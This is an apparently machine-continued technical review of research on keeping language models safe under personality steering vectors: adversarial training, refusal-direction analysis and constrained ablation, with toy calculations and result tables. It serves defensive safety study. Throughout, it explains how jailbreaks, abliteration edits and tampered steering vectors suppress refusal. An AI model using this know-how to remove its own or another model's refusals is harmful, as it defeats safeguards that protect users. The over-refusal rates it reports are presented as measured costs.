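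Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, distinguish two versions of the inner step. The untargeted version makes the refusal as unlikely as possible, even if the model then writes nonsense, while the targeted version makes a particular harmful answer as likely as possible. In their tests, untargeted training did about as well as targeted training against some attacks and much worse against others.

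The two-number example from the discussion of probes shows what the outer step can achieve. Suppose the model refuses when the score 0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂ is above 2. A harmful prompt at (3, 2) scores 3.4. The most damaging change of length ε lowers that score by ε, so the model refuses under every change shorter than 1.4. The personality vector (1, −2) is about 2.24 long, so this guarantee covers steering strengths α up to 1.4 / 2.24, or about 0.6. If training raises the prompt's score to 5.4, the guarantee extends to about α = 1.5.

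### Changing prompts and changing activations

Developers can apply the inner step to the prompt or to the activations. On prompts, it searches for jailbreak wording, which is what an attacker on a hosted service can vary. On activations, it replaces h with h + δ. Adding a steering vector is the special case in which δ = αv for every prompt.

A model trained perfectly against every change up to length ε at some layer would therefore also resist any personality vector added there, as long as α times the vector's length stayed below ε. Real training doesn't guarantee this, because the inner search finds only some of the damaging changes, and only for the prompts in the training set. Sheshadri and colleagues also changed activations only at the prompt's tokens. A personality vector often acts on every token of the answer too, where a harmful passage can begin after a safe opening.

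### Latent adversarial training in 2024

Sheshadri and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct with targeted changes at four layers, spread roughly evenly through the network. The training made the models more likely to refuse harmful requests and less likely to give harmful answers. To protect ordinary use, they mixed harmless conversations into the training for Llama 2 and penalised any change in Llama 3's predictions on such conversations.

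The table gives attack success rates, in per cent, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The last column shows results for latent adversarial training combined with a similar method that changes the embeddings, the numbers that represent each token before the first layer.

| Test | Original model | Refusal training | With adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Prompt rewritten by another model | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
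| Answer forced to begin agreeably | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| Prompt found by token search | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Token search with many examples | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

MMLU accuracy fell modestly, from 63.8% to 61.3%, and the model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests. Training took nine times as much computing as plain refusal training, but an earlier method that searched for adversarial prompts took more than 6,000 times as much. The absolute attack success rates may be too high, because Sheshadri and colleagues estimated from reading answers that, in some cases, most of the attacks the judge counted as successful had failed.

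Although the training changed the model's activations, these tests changed only prompts and openings, so they give no direct evidence that the model resists a steering vector.

### How the training changed refusal

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) compared three versions of Llama-2-7B-chat: the ordinary model, one with adversarial training on embeddings and one with latent adversarial training at layer 4. They computed a refusal direction for each version, then removed it from the activations at every layer and token while the model answered 520 harmful requests.

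| Version of the model | Still refused after losing its own refusal direction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 20.4% | 16.9–23.9% |
| Adversarial training on embeddings | 38.1% | 33.9–42.3% |
| Latent adversarial training | 16.9% | 13.7–20.1% |

The version with latent adversarial training was clearly more vulnerable than the one trained on embeddings. Abbas and colleagues also call it notably worse than the ordinary model, but those two intervals overlap and the difference of 3.5 points could be chance. When they used a direction taken from another version instead, the latent version resisted somewhat better, an improvement they call marginal and not definitive. The direction taken from the latent version did the most damage to all three models.

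To see why, they split the activation differences between harmful and harmless prompts into perpendicular components, ranked by how much of the variation each explains. Latent adversarial training had concentrated refusal in fewer dimensions. The top two components explained about 74% of the variation in the model trained this way, compared with 54% in the ordinary model and 49% in the version trained on embeddings.

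Such concentration could produce both results. If an attacker removes direction u from a refusal signal s, the share of the signal's squared length that remains is

1 − cos²(u, s)

A concentrated refusal signal is easy to estimate. Suppose the direction computed from the latent version has a cosine of 0.95 with that model's signal. Removing the direction leaves about 10% of the signal's squared magnitude. A direction computed from the ordinary model, where refusal is more diffuse, might have a cosine of 0.7 with the same signal, and removing it would leave 51%. On this account, the latent version resists directions computed from the ordinary model because they are poor estimates of its own signal. This gives little protection against anyone who has the latent version's weights, since they can compute a better direction.

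This account is incomplete because most of the added concentration was in the second component, which grew from about 5% to 20%, and removing a single direction cannot eliminate two perpendicular components. Still, testing the trained model with a vector computed before training overstates its resistance to steering, so a tester also needs a vector computed after training.

A much larger comparison gives latent adversarial training a mixed record. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, applied seven defences to eight open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. They used four attacks that edit the weights to remove refusal and one that forces an agreeable opening. Their overall score runs from 0 to 1:

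score = (1 − harm) × min(coherence, directness, 1 − false refusal rate) × share of MMLU accuracy kept

Latent adversarial training averaged an overall score of 0.517, against 0.469 for undefended models, and improved six of the eight models. On Llama-3.2-1B it cut the harm score almost to zero, but the model then refused 86% of harmless prompts, so its overall score fell from 0.376 to 0.087. On Qwen2.5-7B it reduced the harm score from 0.801 to 0.608 when the refusal direction was simply removed, but under an automated search for the most effective edit, the harm score was 0.862 with the training and 0.847 without it. Brugere and colleagues used each method's default settings, so tuning might improve these results.

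INSEP, the paper's own method, averaged 0.799. It trains the model so that harmful and harmless prompts overlap along the refusal direction, while keeping the model's original refusals and answers. The comparison somewhat favours INSEP because it was the only method trained against forced openings. INSEP could also interfere with defences that use probes or conditional steering, because these often depend on the separation that INSEP reduces. A developer who wants to combine INSEP with one of them has to test the two together.

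### Varying the wording of refusals

Concentration may begin with the training data, in which many refusals start with the same words. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, traces the connection through the gradient, the quantity that training uses to decide how to change the model. For the first token of a refusal, the gradient at the last layer's activation is

g = −w_r + Wp

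Here w_r is the vector for the refusal's first token, and Wp is the average of all token vectors, weighted by the model's current predictions. If every refusal begins with "I", every example contributes the same −w_r term, and training pushes all the activations in much the same direction.

Labunets measures the spread with the stable rank, which is roughly the number of directions that carry substantial weight. For the first tokens alone,

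stable rank = 1 / (share of refusals that begin with the most common token)

Sixteen equally common openings give a stable rank of 16. If 80% of refusals begin with "I", the stable rank is 1.25 no matter how varied the other openings are. So a developer needs to balance the openings, and adding a few unusual refusals to a set that all begin the same way will barely help.

To test this, Labunets paired 40 harmless chemistry questions with refusals that used 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first tokens, and fine-tuned a separate copy of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct on each set. Training stopped when a copy first refused at least 60% of the time. More varied openings raised the stable rank of the activations and made removing the refusal direction less effective. The experiment used only one very small model, and an attacker could remove several directions instead of one. Labunets considers varied refusals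 unlikely to be a complete defence.

An earlier method, described in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025), varied the whole refusal by training models on long, structured refusals to 4,289 harmful prompts. After an edit removed the refusal direction, Llama-2-7B still refused 92.7% of the time and Qwen2.5-3B 90.9%. The edit also lowered the Llama model's coherence score from 100% to 89.1%.

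For a model with a personality, some of the variety could come from refusals in the character's voice. That would help the model stay in character when it declines. It would also cause refusal detectors that search for stock phrases to miss these refusals.

### Matching activations across prompts

Activation consistency training teaches a model to process a disguised harmful request as it would the plain one. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, start with pairs of prompts, each a harmful request and a jailbreak version of it. The training minimises

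Σ over layers and tokens of ‖h_trained(jailbreak) − h_original(plain request)‖²

The sum covers only the final tokens that the two prompts share, typically about six, which mark the end of the user's message and the start of the model's turn. The target is the original model's activation, so the method needs no written refusals, but the original model must already refuse the plain request.

Shah and colleagues trained five open reasoning models, the largest with about 20 billion parameters, each on roughly 100 such pairs and 100 harmless prompts. Fixed jailbreaks then succeeded at most 4% of the time against four of the five. They also used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model against each defended model. It succeeded nearly 100% of the time against the undefended models and almost never against three of the defended ones. The comparison method, which trains on the written answers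 instead of the activations, resisted attacks much less reliably. MMLU accuracy stayed within a few points of the original.

The defended models also tended to refuse when the researchers replaced their chain of thought with one that ended with a decision to answer. The refusal decision therefore seems to form before the reasoning begins, at the tokens where the training acted.

Shah and colleagues averaged the difference between the trained and original models' activations to get one direction per layer. Subtracting these directions from the trained Qwen3-8B had little effect at a strength of 1, but at a strength of 10 it largely cancelled the defence, and the model complied with most jailbreaks. Adding them to the original model at a strength of 10 made it refuse almost all jailbreaks, along with about 21% of harmless prompts.

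A personality vector would rarely point directly against the refusal direction, so it should weaken refusal less than a vector of the same size that does. A developer can check the overlap by computing the cosine between the personality vector and the refusal direction. A cosine near zero is mildly reassuring at best, since a vector can also suppress refusal in other ways.

### Comparing ways of training refusal

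Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, asked whether the choice of ordinary safety training affects how steering later changes a model. They trained three base models in three ways: supervised fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning with a written chain of thought that justifies each safety decision, and ORPO, a form of preference training that raises the probability of a good answer relative to a bad one.

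The table gives unsteered results in per cent. WildJailbreak and StrongREJECT supply harmful prompts, and the false refusals are on 250 harmless XSTest prompts.

| Model | Training | WildJailbreak attack success | StrongREJECT attack success | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Supervised | 47.8 | 34.3 | 59.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | With reasoning | 45.3 | 6.7 | 42.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ORPO | 21.8 | 1.2 | 34.4 |
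| Gemma-2-9B | Supervised | 44.2 | 31.0 | 36.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | With reasoning | 38.6 | 7.9 | 0.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | ORPO | 3.4 | 0.0 | 31.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Supervised | 35.3 | 7.4 | 62.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | With reasoning | 36.6 | 4.3 | 24.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | ORPO | 18.8 | 3.8 | 32.0 |

ORPO gave the lowest attack success on almost every test, and reasoning gave the fewest false refusals on Gemma and Qwen. ORPO's advantage may come partly from its data, since it used a different set of 11,179 prompts while the other two methods shared a set of 20,000.

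The steering results are harder to apply, because Nguyen and colleagues mostly steered toward refusal. On Gemma, steering lowered attack success by up to 18.8 points after training with reasoning and by 8 points after supervised fine-tuning. A model that moves easily toward refusal may also move easily away from it, so the larger drop after training with reasoning could indicate weaker robustness. On Llama, steering at α = 10 reduced accuracy on a set of MMLU questions to between 0% and 4%, whichever training method they used.

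In one test, Nguyen and colleagues steered the ORPO version of Gemma away from refusal, which is the direction that matters for personality steering. Its false refusal rate fell from 31.2% to 20.4%, while attack success rose only marginally. This suggests that preference training can leave a margin of safety under steering. But the test covered only one model, which began with far too many refusals, and the vector did not represent a personality trait. Small differences in this study are also unreliable, because on one checkpoint 7% of harmless prompts changed from refusal to compliance between two supposedly identical runs.

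### A model trained to notice steering

A model might be able to resist steering if it could detect it. *Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera and Africa, 2025) fine-tuned seven open models to report when someone had added a vector to their activations and to name the concept it represented. The best, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of added vectors for concepts it had not seen in training and raised no false alarms.

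Training the model to detect steering did not make it resist steering, and made it less safe. Without steering, Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 1% of 100 harmful requests before the training and 23% after it. When the researchers added a vector toward compliance, the trained model complied 32 to 36 percentage points more often than the original at every strength they tried.

Fonseca Rivera and Africa offer two reasons. The first is that the part of the computation that produces the report of steering does not feed back to correct the answer. The second is that fine-tuning can reduce refusals even when the training data is harmless, and their training set combined detection examples with ordinary instructions but had no examples of refusing. Fine-tuning a model on the ordinary instructions alone would help show how much of the damage came from learning to detect vectors.

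The trained models were also easier to steer toward wrong answers on factual questions, by 4 to 25 points. Some of that increase came from better fluency. At the highest steering strength, 55% of the original Qwen 32B's answers were too incoherent to count as the intended wrong answer, while the trained version's answers stayed readable. Training also lowered general ability, with Gemma 2 9B's accuracy falling from 73.9% to 51.1% on MMLU and from 82.8% to 13.0% on school mathematics.

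Fonseca Rivera and Africa conclude that resistance probably needs its own training objective, one that rewards correct behaviour while the vector is present. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, found that Llama-3.3-70B explicitly corrected itself in the middle of a steered answer 3.8% of the time and then returned to the topic. They could strengthen this tendency by fine-tuning on examples of self-correction. They warn that a model cannot distinguish harmful steering from useful steering, so training it to resist steering in general might suppress the personality along with the harm.

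### Whether the results carry over to personality vectors

The attacks in these studies target refusal, while a personality vector targets a trait. A vector intended only to change a trait can still make a model's behaviour harmful. On steered Llama-3.1-8B, the cooperative and conscientious persona was the most harmful one that Li, Yang and colleagues tested.

The difference in direction is a more serious obstacle. Zhong and Li measured the cosine between their compliant persona vector and the refusal direction at −0.18 on Llama and −0.28 on Qwen2.5-7B, so about 3% and 8% of the persona vector's squared length lies along the refusal direction. Training a model to refuse without its refusal direction therefore prepares it for a very different change from the one the persona vector makes. The persona vector also seemed to block refusals at a late stage, after the model had computed them, so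 spreading the refusal signal over more directions earlier might not help.

Latent adversarial training is more promising here because its inner step can search in every direction. Its protection depends on the personality vector, at the strength in use, being shorter than the changes the model was trained on. Developers have to compare these lengths for their own model because steering strengths (α) are not comparable between studies.

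The developer's control over the vector helps the defence. Brugere and colleagues concede that INSEP offers no guarantee against every attacker, but a hosted service has to withstand only the vectors and strengths it will use, combined with whatever prompts users send. Zhong and Li found that removing a random direction did nothing to undo their persona's effect, which suggests the damage was specific enough for training to target.

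Several studies come close to training a model to keep refusing under steering, but none does exactly that. *Disentangling Intent from Role* (2026) trains a model to make the same safety decision whatever persona a prompt assigns. But prompted and steered personas had very different effects on Llama, so success with prompts may not transfer to steering. *Making Your LLMs More Objective* (2026) presents Trait-Invariant Safety Tuning, which aims to reduce the effect of traits on refusal decisions. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) reports that adversarial training on statements from personality questionnaires improved safety even though the training data contained no harmful requests. Preventative steering, which Tang and colleagues studied, adds a persona vector during fine-tuning but removes it before use. Feng and colleagues list joint training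 for personality and safety as future work.

### Training against a known vector

A developer who knows the vectors in advance could replace the open-ended inner search with a search over the service's own settings. Let S be the set of vectors and strengths in use. One possible objective is

min over θ of [ Σ over harmful prompts of max over s in S of L(refusal under s) + λ × Σ over harmless prompts of D(s) ]

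D(s) measures how far the trained model's next-token predictions under setting s differ from the original model's under the same setting. This second term trains the model to keep its personality on harmless prompts, and λ sets the term's weight. The inner step only has to run each harmful prompt under several settings and keep the worst one.

A service that blends traits has too many settings to train on all of them. Five strengths on each of five dimensions already give 5⁵ = 3,125 blends, so training would have to sample a few for each prompt. The developer should leave some blends out of training to test whether the protection extends to them.

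A variant could be based on activation consistency training. The developer would run each harmful prompt with and without steering, and train the later layers to produce similar activations in both cases. This would in effect teach the model to drop its steered personality when a request is harmful.

Both proposals are untested. Problems are likely with borderline requests, where the model must either stay in character or decline. The harmless prompts should therefore include many on sensitive subjects.

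### Train first, then extract the vector again

Safety training changes a model's activations, so a personality vector computed before training may no longer match the trained model. Nguyen and colleagues found that each of their training methods moved the refusal direction away from the base model's and from those of the other methods. A trait vector could shift in the same way, and steering with the old vector might then look safe only because it no longer produces the trait.

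1. Run the full test procedure described earlier on the original model, with steering off and on, and measure its general ability.
2. Train the model, with refusals to harmful requests and good answers to harmless ones in the data throughout.
3. Test the trained model with steering off. If it now complies with more harmful requests than the original did, the training has failed, however well it resists the vector.
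4. Extract the personality vector again from the trained model, with the same texts as before. Choose the layer and steering strength afresh.
5. Repeat the full procedure with the new vector and with the old one.

Step 3 would have detected the harm in *Steering Awareness*. The formula for the share of safety recovered should also keep the original model's unsteered rate as A₀. Using the trained model's rate would have raised the baseline from 1% to 23% and hidden that 22-percentage-point increase.

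The comparison in step 5 should be at equal trait expression, not equal α. Suppose training lowers attack success from 62% to 20% at α = 1, but also lowers the trait score from 85 to 55. If raising α to 1.8 restores the trait score to 85 and attack success is then 50%, the reduction at equal trait expression is 12 points, not 42.

Some developers build the personality into the weights so that nothing has to be added while the model runs. The order of safety training and adding the personality matters most for them. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) found that such edits persisted through routine fine-tuning in five models, even when the steered behaviour disappeared. Further training could also bring the behaviour back while the edit stayed in place. Safety training on top of such an edit might therefore hide a problem without removing it. It is safer to train a copy without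 the edit and add the personality last.

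## Removing the part of the steering vector that weakens refusal

A developer can also remove the part of the steering vector that weakens refusal, without changing the model's weights. The developer does this once, before deployment, and it does not slow the model's replies. The evidence for this defence is more direct than for those discussed so far, because researchers have measured attack success, false refusals and the strength of the intended behaviour on the same steered models. However, most of their vectors steered behaviours such as power-seeking rather than Big Five traits, and they tested only open models with at most 32 billion parameters.

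### How overlap with the refusal direction predicts harm

Li, Fastowski and colleagues audited steering vectors for nine behaviours on six models. The behaviours included flattery, hallucination, survival instinct and openness, the only Big Five trait among them. To build each vector, they gave the model multiple-choice questions and recorded the activation at the answer letter. They subtracted the average for answers that lacked the behaviour from the average for answers that showed it. Depending on the behaviour, steering raised attack success by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50.

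The meaning of a behaviour was a poor guide to its effect. Steering toward flattery generally made models easier to attack, which is unsurprising, but steering toward coordination with other AI systems made them harder to attack. The cosine similarity between the vector and the refusal direction was a much better guide. For the refusal direction, the researchers computed a candidate at each layer with Arditi and colleagues' method. They kept the one whose removal suppressed refusals most, as long as removing it barely changed the answers to harmless prompts. They measured each vector's effect as

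change per unit of α = (attack success at α = 1.5 − attack success at α = −1.5) / 3

and fitted a straight line for each model, with the cosine as the predictor. The table gives the share of the variation in this effect that the cosine explained, in per cent.

| Model | Plain requests | Template that sets the opening | Template that forbids refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 66 | 2 | 88 |
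| Llama-2-7B | 90 | 87 | 94 |
| Gemma-7B | 85 | 87 | 64 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92 | 85 | 88 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61 | 91 | 98 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 84 | 88 | 91 |

The relationship was strong in all but one case. On Qwen2.5-7B, with the template that sets the opening, a 0.1 decrease in cosine was associated with an increase in attack success of about 12.5 percentage points per unit of α. Each line is based on only nine vectors, so the percentages are less precise than they look.

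With the same template, the line was much steeper for the largest Qwen model than for Llama-2-7B. Li, Fastowski and colleagues conclude that larger models are more sensitive to the overlap, but longer steering vectors could also produce a steeper line, because cosine similarity ignores length. Li and Kasneci had to use weaker steering when training on Qwen2.5-14B because its activations are larger at the steered layer.

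The overlap also explains some of the differences between personality traits on steered Llama-3.1-8B, although Li, Yang and colleagues do not claim that it predicts them in other models. A developer can use the cosine to decide which vectors to test first, but not as a substitute for testing.

### Subtracting the overlap

The obvious repair is to subtract the overlap before using the vector:

v′ = v − (v · r) r

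Here r is the refusal direction scaled to length one, and v · r is the length of v's component along it. Arditi and colleagues applied the same formula to a model's activations to disable refusal. Applying it to the steering vector instead leaves the model's own refusal signal in place and only stops the vector from shifting it.

In the toy model used earlier, the carelessness vector is v = (2, −1, −1), and the model refuses when the second number of the activation is above 0.5. The refusal direction is therefore r = (0, 1, 0), and v · r = −1. The repaired vector is

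(2, −1, −1) − (−1) × (0, 1, 0) = (2, 0, −1)

A harmful prompt gives the activation h = (1, 2, 0). At α = 2, the original vector moves it to (5, 0, −2) and the model complies. The repaired vector moves it to (5, 2, −2) and the model refuses, as it would at any α. The repair also weakens the trait somewhat, because the repaired vector moves the activation only 83% as far in the original direction. This share is 1 − cos²(v, r), where the cosine is −0.41.

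Subtracting this part of the steering vector helped only a little on real models. Averaged over behaviours, strengths and attacks, it reduced the size of the change in attack success by 11% on Qwen2.5-3B, by 25% on Llama-2-7B and by 15% to 20% on the other four models. The subtraction changes only the overlap, so the overlap causes some of the harm, but apparently only a small part of it.

The average counts both increases and decreases in attack success. Part of the reduction therefore comes from repairing vectors that pointed toward refusal, which removes the protection they gave. Repairing these vectors isn't necessary for safety, although it may reduce false refusals.

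Simple repair worked much better on vectors that an attacker had tampered with. In *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface*, Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) used it to recover, on average, about 82% of the lost safety. The tampered vectors had cosines of 0.22 to 0.59 with the direction that suppresses refusal, compared with at most 0.10 for the clean ones. A large overlap makes repair easier because most of the harm comes from the one component that the subtraction removes. An ordinary personality vector is closer to the clean ones. Repairing Zhong and Li's persona vector on Llama this way would remove only about 3% of its squared length.

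### Why simple repair leaves damage behind

Li, Fastowski and colleagues give two reasons why harm remains. One is that refusal may depend on several directions, so a vector with no overlap with r can still oppose the others. Suppose the toy model refuses when the second and third numbers add up to more than 0.5. The harmful prompt at (1, 2, 0) still scores 2 without steering. At α = 2, the original vector lowers the score to −2 and the repaired vector lowers it to 0, so the model doesn't refuse in either case.

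There is good evidence that real models have more than one refusal direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a search for cones, which are sets of directions where each direction, and any mixture of them without negative weights, controls refusal. The search found cones of up to five dimensions in every model tested. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports that removing one direction leaves other refusal components in place.

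Subtracting a steering vector's component along one refusal direction can leave much of its push against another, because the directions for different kinds of refusal typically have a cosine of about 0.5. If the vector points directly against the direction for one kind of refusal and the developer subtracts its component along the direction for another, 1 − 0.5², or 75%, of the original push against the first remains.

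In the newest study, *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) extracted sets of one, two, three and five directions from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. One direction was enough to switch safety refusals on or off, and adding more barely helped, which seems to support the single-direction view. But different extraction methods gave distinct directions that worked about equally well, so a vector can weaken refusal without overlapping with the particular direction that one method finds.

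Wang and colleagues also tested refusals unrelated to safety by telling the model to decline every request. Even five directions could not reliably control these refusals. Removing the directions had little effect on Llama and made Qwen's answers incoherent. A repair that protects safety refusals may therefore do nothing for a persona whose system prompt tells it to decline off-topic questions, so those refusals need a separate test.

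The other reason is that simple repair removes the overlap only at the layer where the developer adds the vector, and later layers can recreate it. Each layer transforms the activations it receives, so a change that is perpendicular to the refusal direction at layer 18 may not be perpendicular to it at layer 22.

### Learning which direction to remove

Constrained ablation, which Li and Kasneci introduced in August 2026, searches for the direction to remove by looking at how the steered model behaves. It replaces r with a learned direction u, also of length one, and then stretches the result back to the original vector's length:

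v* = (v − (v · u) u) × ‖v‖ / ‖v − (v · u) u‖

Removing one learned direction can be enough even when refusal uses several. In the toy model with two refusal numbers, the direction u = (0, 0.71, 0.71) points along both. Removing it from the steering vector (2, −1, −1) leaves (2, 0, 0), which no longer changes the refusal score.

The search starts from a random u and tries to make the steered model refuse harmful prompts at least as readily as the unsteered one. It has to do this within two limits, one on how much of the steering effect it may lose and one on false refusals:

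minimise L_safety, subject to L_effect ≤ ε_e and L_false ≤ ε_f

Training needs a measure of refusal that changes smoothly as u changes, which a judge's yes-or-no verdict does not. Li and Kasneci therefore use the probabilities of a small set R of words and word pieces that are common in refusals, such as "sorry" and "cannot". The set has 17 entries for the Qwen models and 10 for Llama. For two models that assign probabilities p and q to the next token, the refusal divergence is

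D_R(p‖q) = Σ over s in R of p(s) log[p(s) / q(s)]

Suppose the unsteered model gives "cannot" a probability of 0.8 and the steered model gives it 0.2. This token adds 0.8 × log 4, or about 1.1, to the divergence. If the steered model instead gives it 0.9, the token adds about −0.09. Because the value can be negative, making the steered model refuse more readily than the unsteered one can improve the search's score.

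The three losses are averages over prompts and over the tokens of a stored answer:

- L_safety = average of D_R(unsteered‖repaired) on harmful prompts
- L_false = average of D_R(repaired‖unsteered) on harmless prompts
- L_effect = average of D_KL(repaired‖original steered) on prompts that bring out the behaviour

D_KL is the same sum taken over the whole vocabulary, so L_effect penalises any change in what the steered model would write, not just changes in refusal words. The refusal losses cover the first four tokens of an answer, and the effect loss covers sixteen. Li and Kasneci set ε_f to 0 to keep the repair from raising false refusals above the unsteered level. They set ε_e to 0.003 on the Qwen models and 0.005 on Llama, the smallest values that brought safety close to the baseline.

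### The primal-dual updates

The simplest way to combine the three losses would be to add them with fixed weights, but the right weights differ between vectors and strengths. Li and Kasneci let the weights change during training. They solve

min over u, max over λ_e, λ_f ≥ 0 of [ L_safety + λ_e(L_effect − ε_e) + λ_f(L_false − ε_f) ]

where λ_e and λ_f act as the prices of breaking the two limits. Each training step works as follows:

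1. Compute the repaired vector from the current u, run the model on a batch of each kind of prompt, and calculate the three losses.
2. Move u slightly in the direction that lowers the bracketed total, then scale it back to length one.
3. Update each price by the amount of the violation. For the steering effect, λ_e becomes max(0, λ_e + η(L_effect − ε_e)), where η sets the size of the step. The update for λ_f has the same form.

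On Qwen2.5-7B, λ_e starts at 0.4, η is 0.25 and ε_e is 0.003. If L_effect is 0.023, the violation is 0.02 and λ_e rises to 0.405, so preserving the steering effect counts for slightly more in the next step. If L_effect is only 0.001, λ_e falls slightly and safety can count for more in the search.

This procedure may not find the best direction, or even one that meets both limits exactly. In practice, the penalty weights usually settled and the violations ended close to zero. The method also needs more tuning than you might expect from the formula, and Li and Kasneci adjusted η and the starting weights for each model.

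The researchers trained the vector without changing the model's weights, using 1,844 harmful prompts, 1,000 harmless prompts that look harmful, and 800 or 900 prompts for the steered behaviour. They sent the harmful prompts either unmodified or inside one of three jailbreak templates. They trained at strengths of ±0.5, except on Qwen2.5-14B, where they used ±0.25. Training one vector took about 90 minutes on a single A100 GPU for the two smaller models and about two hours on a single H200 for the 14B model.

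### Attack success after each repair

Li and Kasneci tested vectors for three behaviours: corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), power-seeking, and self-awareness (here, confidence in being a capable language model). They used plain requests from JailbreakBench and six kinds of jailbreak. The table gives percentage attack success rates at α = 1, as scored by the StrongREJECT judge. The mean covers all behaviours and attacks, and the worst case is the highest rate for any single combination of behaviour and attack.

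| | Qwen2.5-7B, mean | Worst | Qwen2.5-14B, mean | Worst | Llama-3.1-8B, mean | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered baseline | 24.5 | 43.5 | 9.0 | 20.6 | 1.5 | 4.7 |
| Original steering | 35.0 | 63.5 | 26.8 | 59.5 | 12.5 | 51.2 |
| Simple repair | 33.6 | 61.4 | 18.8 | 35.9 | 10.8 | 51.4 |
| Constrained ablation | 15.7 | 29.5 | 7.5 | 20.3 | 2.3 | 8.3 |

The share of safety recovered with simple repair was 13% on Qwen2.5-7B, 45% on Qwen2.5-14B and 15% on Llama. With constrained ablation, it was 93% on Llama and more than 100% on both Qwen models. Simple repair did not improve the worst case on Llama, where about half of the attacks still succeeded.

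Qwen2.5-7B was still unsafe after the repair, despite recovering more than 100%. It gave harmful answers to more than 15% of requests. Its rate of harmful answers was high even without steering because six of the seven settings were jailbreaks.

The repair also worked against attacks not used in training. GCG searches for a string of tokens that breaks the model's refusal, AutoDAN evolves readable jailbreak prompts, and PAIR uses another language model to rewrite the request repeatedly. The table shows how much steering at α = 1 changed attack success from the unsteered baseline, in percentage points, first for the original vector and then for the repaired one.

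| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +5.6 → −10.5 | +16.2 → −19.2 | +5.5 → +1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +16.9 → +0.7 | +36.7 → +2.5 | +8.0 → +2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +12.4 → +1.9 | +14.3 → +0.1 | +8.2 → +1.5 |

Of the three attacks, only PAIR stayed more than a point above the baseline on every model. The remaining increases are small, but PAIR is the closest of the three to what a persistent user of a hosted service would do.

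Li and Kasneci report that, averaged over the three behaviours, the repaired vectors kept attack success within 5 points of the baseline at every strength from −1.5 to 1.5. But with the corrigibility vector on Llama at α = 1.5, attack success was 12.5 points above the baseline under one template and 10.8 points above under another. The original vector had raised both by about 47 points, so the repair removed most of the increase. α = 1.5 is three times the training strength, and a developer who steers at that strength should probably train at a strength closer to the one in use.

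### Steering that harms in both directions

On Llama-3.1-8B, the original vectors often raised attack success at negative strengths as well as positive ones. At α = −1.5, AutoDAN's success rate was 23.6 points higher than without steering. Overlap with a single refusal direction cannot explain this, or why both ends of most personality traits were dangerous on this model.

Constrained ablation eliminated the increase in AutoDAN attack success at α = −1.5. The ablated vector is the same length as the original, so length alone cannot have caused the increase. This result is encouraging for personality vectors on Llama, although Li, Yang and colleagues steered at eight layers and Li and Kasneci steered at one.

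The results on the Qwen models are harder to interpret, because the repaired vectors often made them safer than they were without steering. Li and Kasneci conclude that a steering vector contains a separate component that damages safety and contributes little to the intended behaviour. But subtracting a learned direction can also add a push toward refusal that the original vector lacked. Suppose the first number of an activation represents the trait and the second represents refusal, and the steering vector is (1, 0), which has no effect on refusal. Removing its component along u = (0.6, −0.8) gives (0.64, 0.48), which pushes toward refusal.

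Training at positive and negative strengths should discourage this, since the reversed vector would make the model less likely to refuse. Yet at α = −1 the repaired vectors also left both Qwen models below the baseline on every attack. Perhaps some jailbreaks fail whenever something disturbs the activations they rely on. Steering with random vectors of the same length would test that. The measured gain in safety is real either way, but it is weaker evidence for a separate harmful component than Li and Kasneci suggest.

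### How much of the steering effect survives

To check whether the repaired vectors still produced the intended behaviour, Li and Kasneci had GPT-4o score that behaviour in each answer from 0 to 10, then compared how much the original and repaired vectors changed the score. At α = ±1, the repaired vectors kept on average 104.9% of the original effect on Qwen2.5-7B, 112.6% on Llama and 87.6% on Qwen2.5-14B. At positive strengths on Qwen2.5-14B, they kept only about 75%.

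Li and Kasneci take the values above 100% as a sign that the harmful component partly counteracted the intended behaviour. Rescaling the repaired vector to its original length may also raise these values, because it strengthens the remaining components.

A developer can set the limit ε_e to keep more of the behaviour or to gain more safety. The next table shows this trade-off for the power-seeking vector on Qwen2.5-14B, with changes measured from the unsteered baseline.

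| Setting | Attack success (points) | Behaviour score | Share of effect kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original vector | +9.9 | +1.64 | 100% |
| ε_e = 0.001 | −2.7 | +1.52 | 93% |
| ε_e = 0.005 | −3.4 | +0.98 | 60% |
| ε_e = 0.01 | −4.0 | +0.65 | 40% |

The tightest limit is clearly the best of these, because loosening it removes more than half of the behaviour and improves safety by only 1.3 points. Li and Kasneci used a looser limit of 0.003 in their main tests on this model, so some of the effect lost in those tests was probably avoidable.

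Repairing the vectors did not undo other side effects of steering. On Llama at α = 1, the original vectors lowered accuracy on school mathematics by 5.6 to 6.8 points, and the repaired vectors lowered it by 6.2 to 7.2 points.

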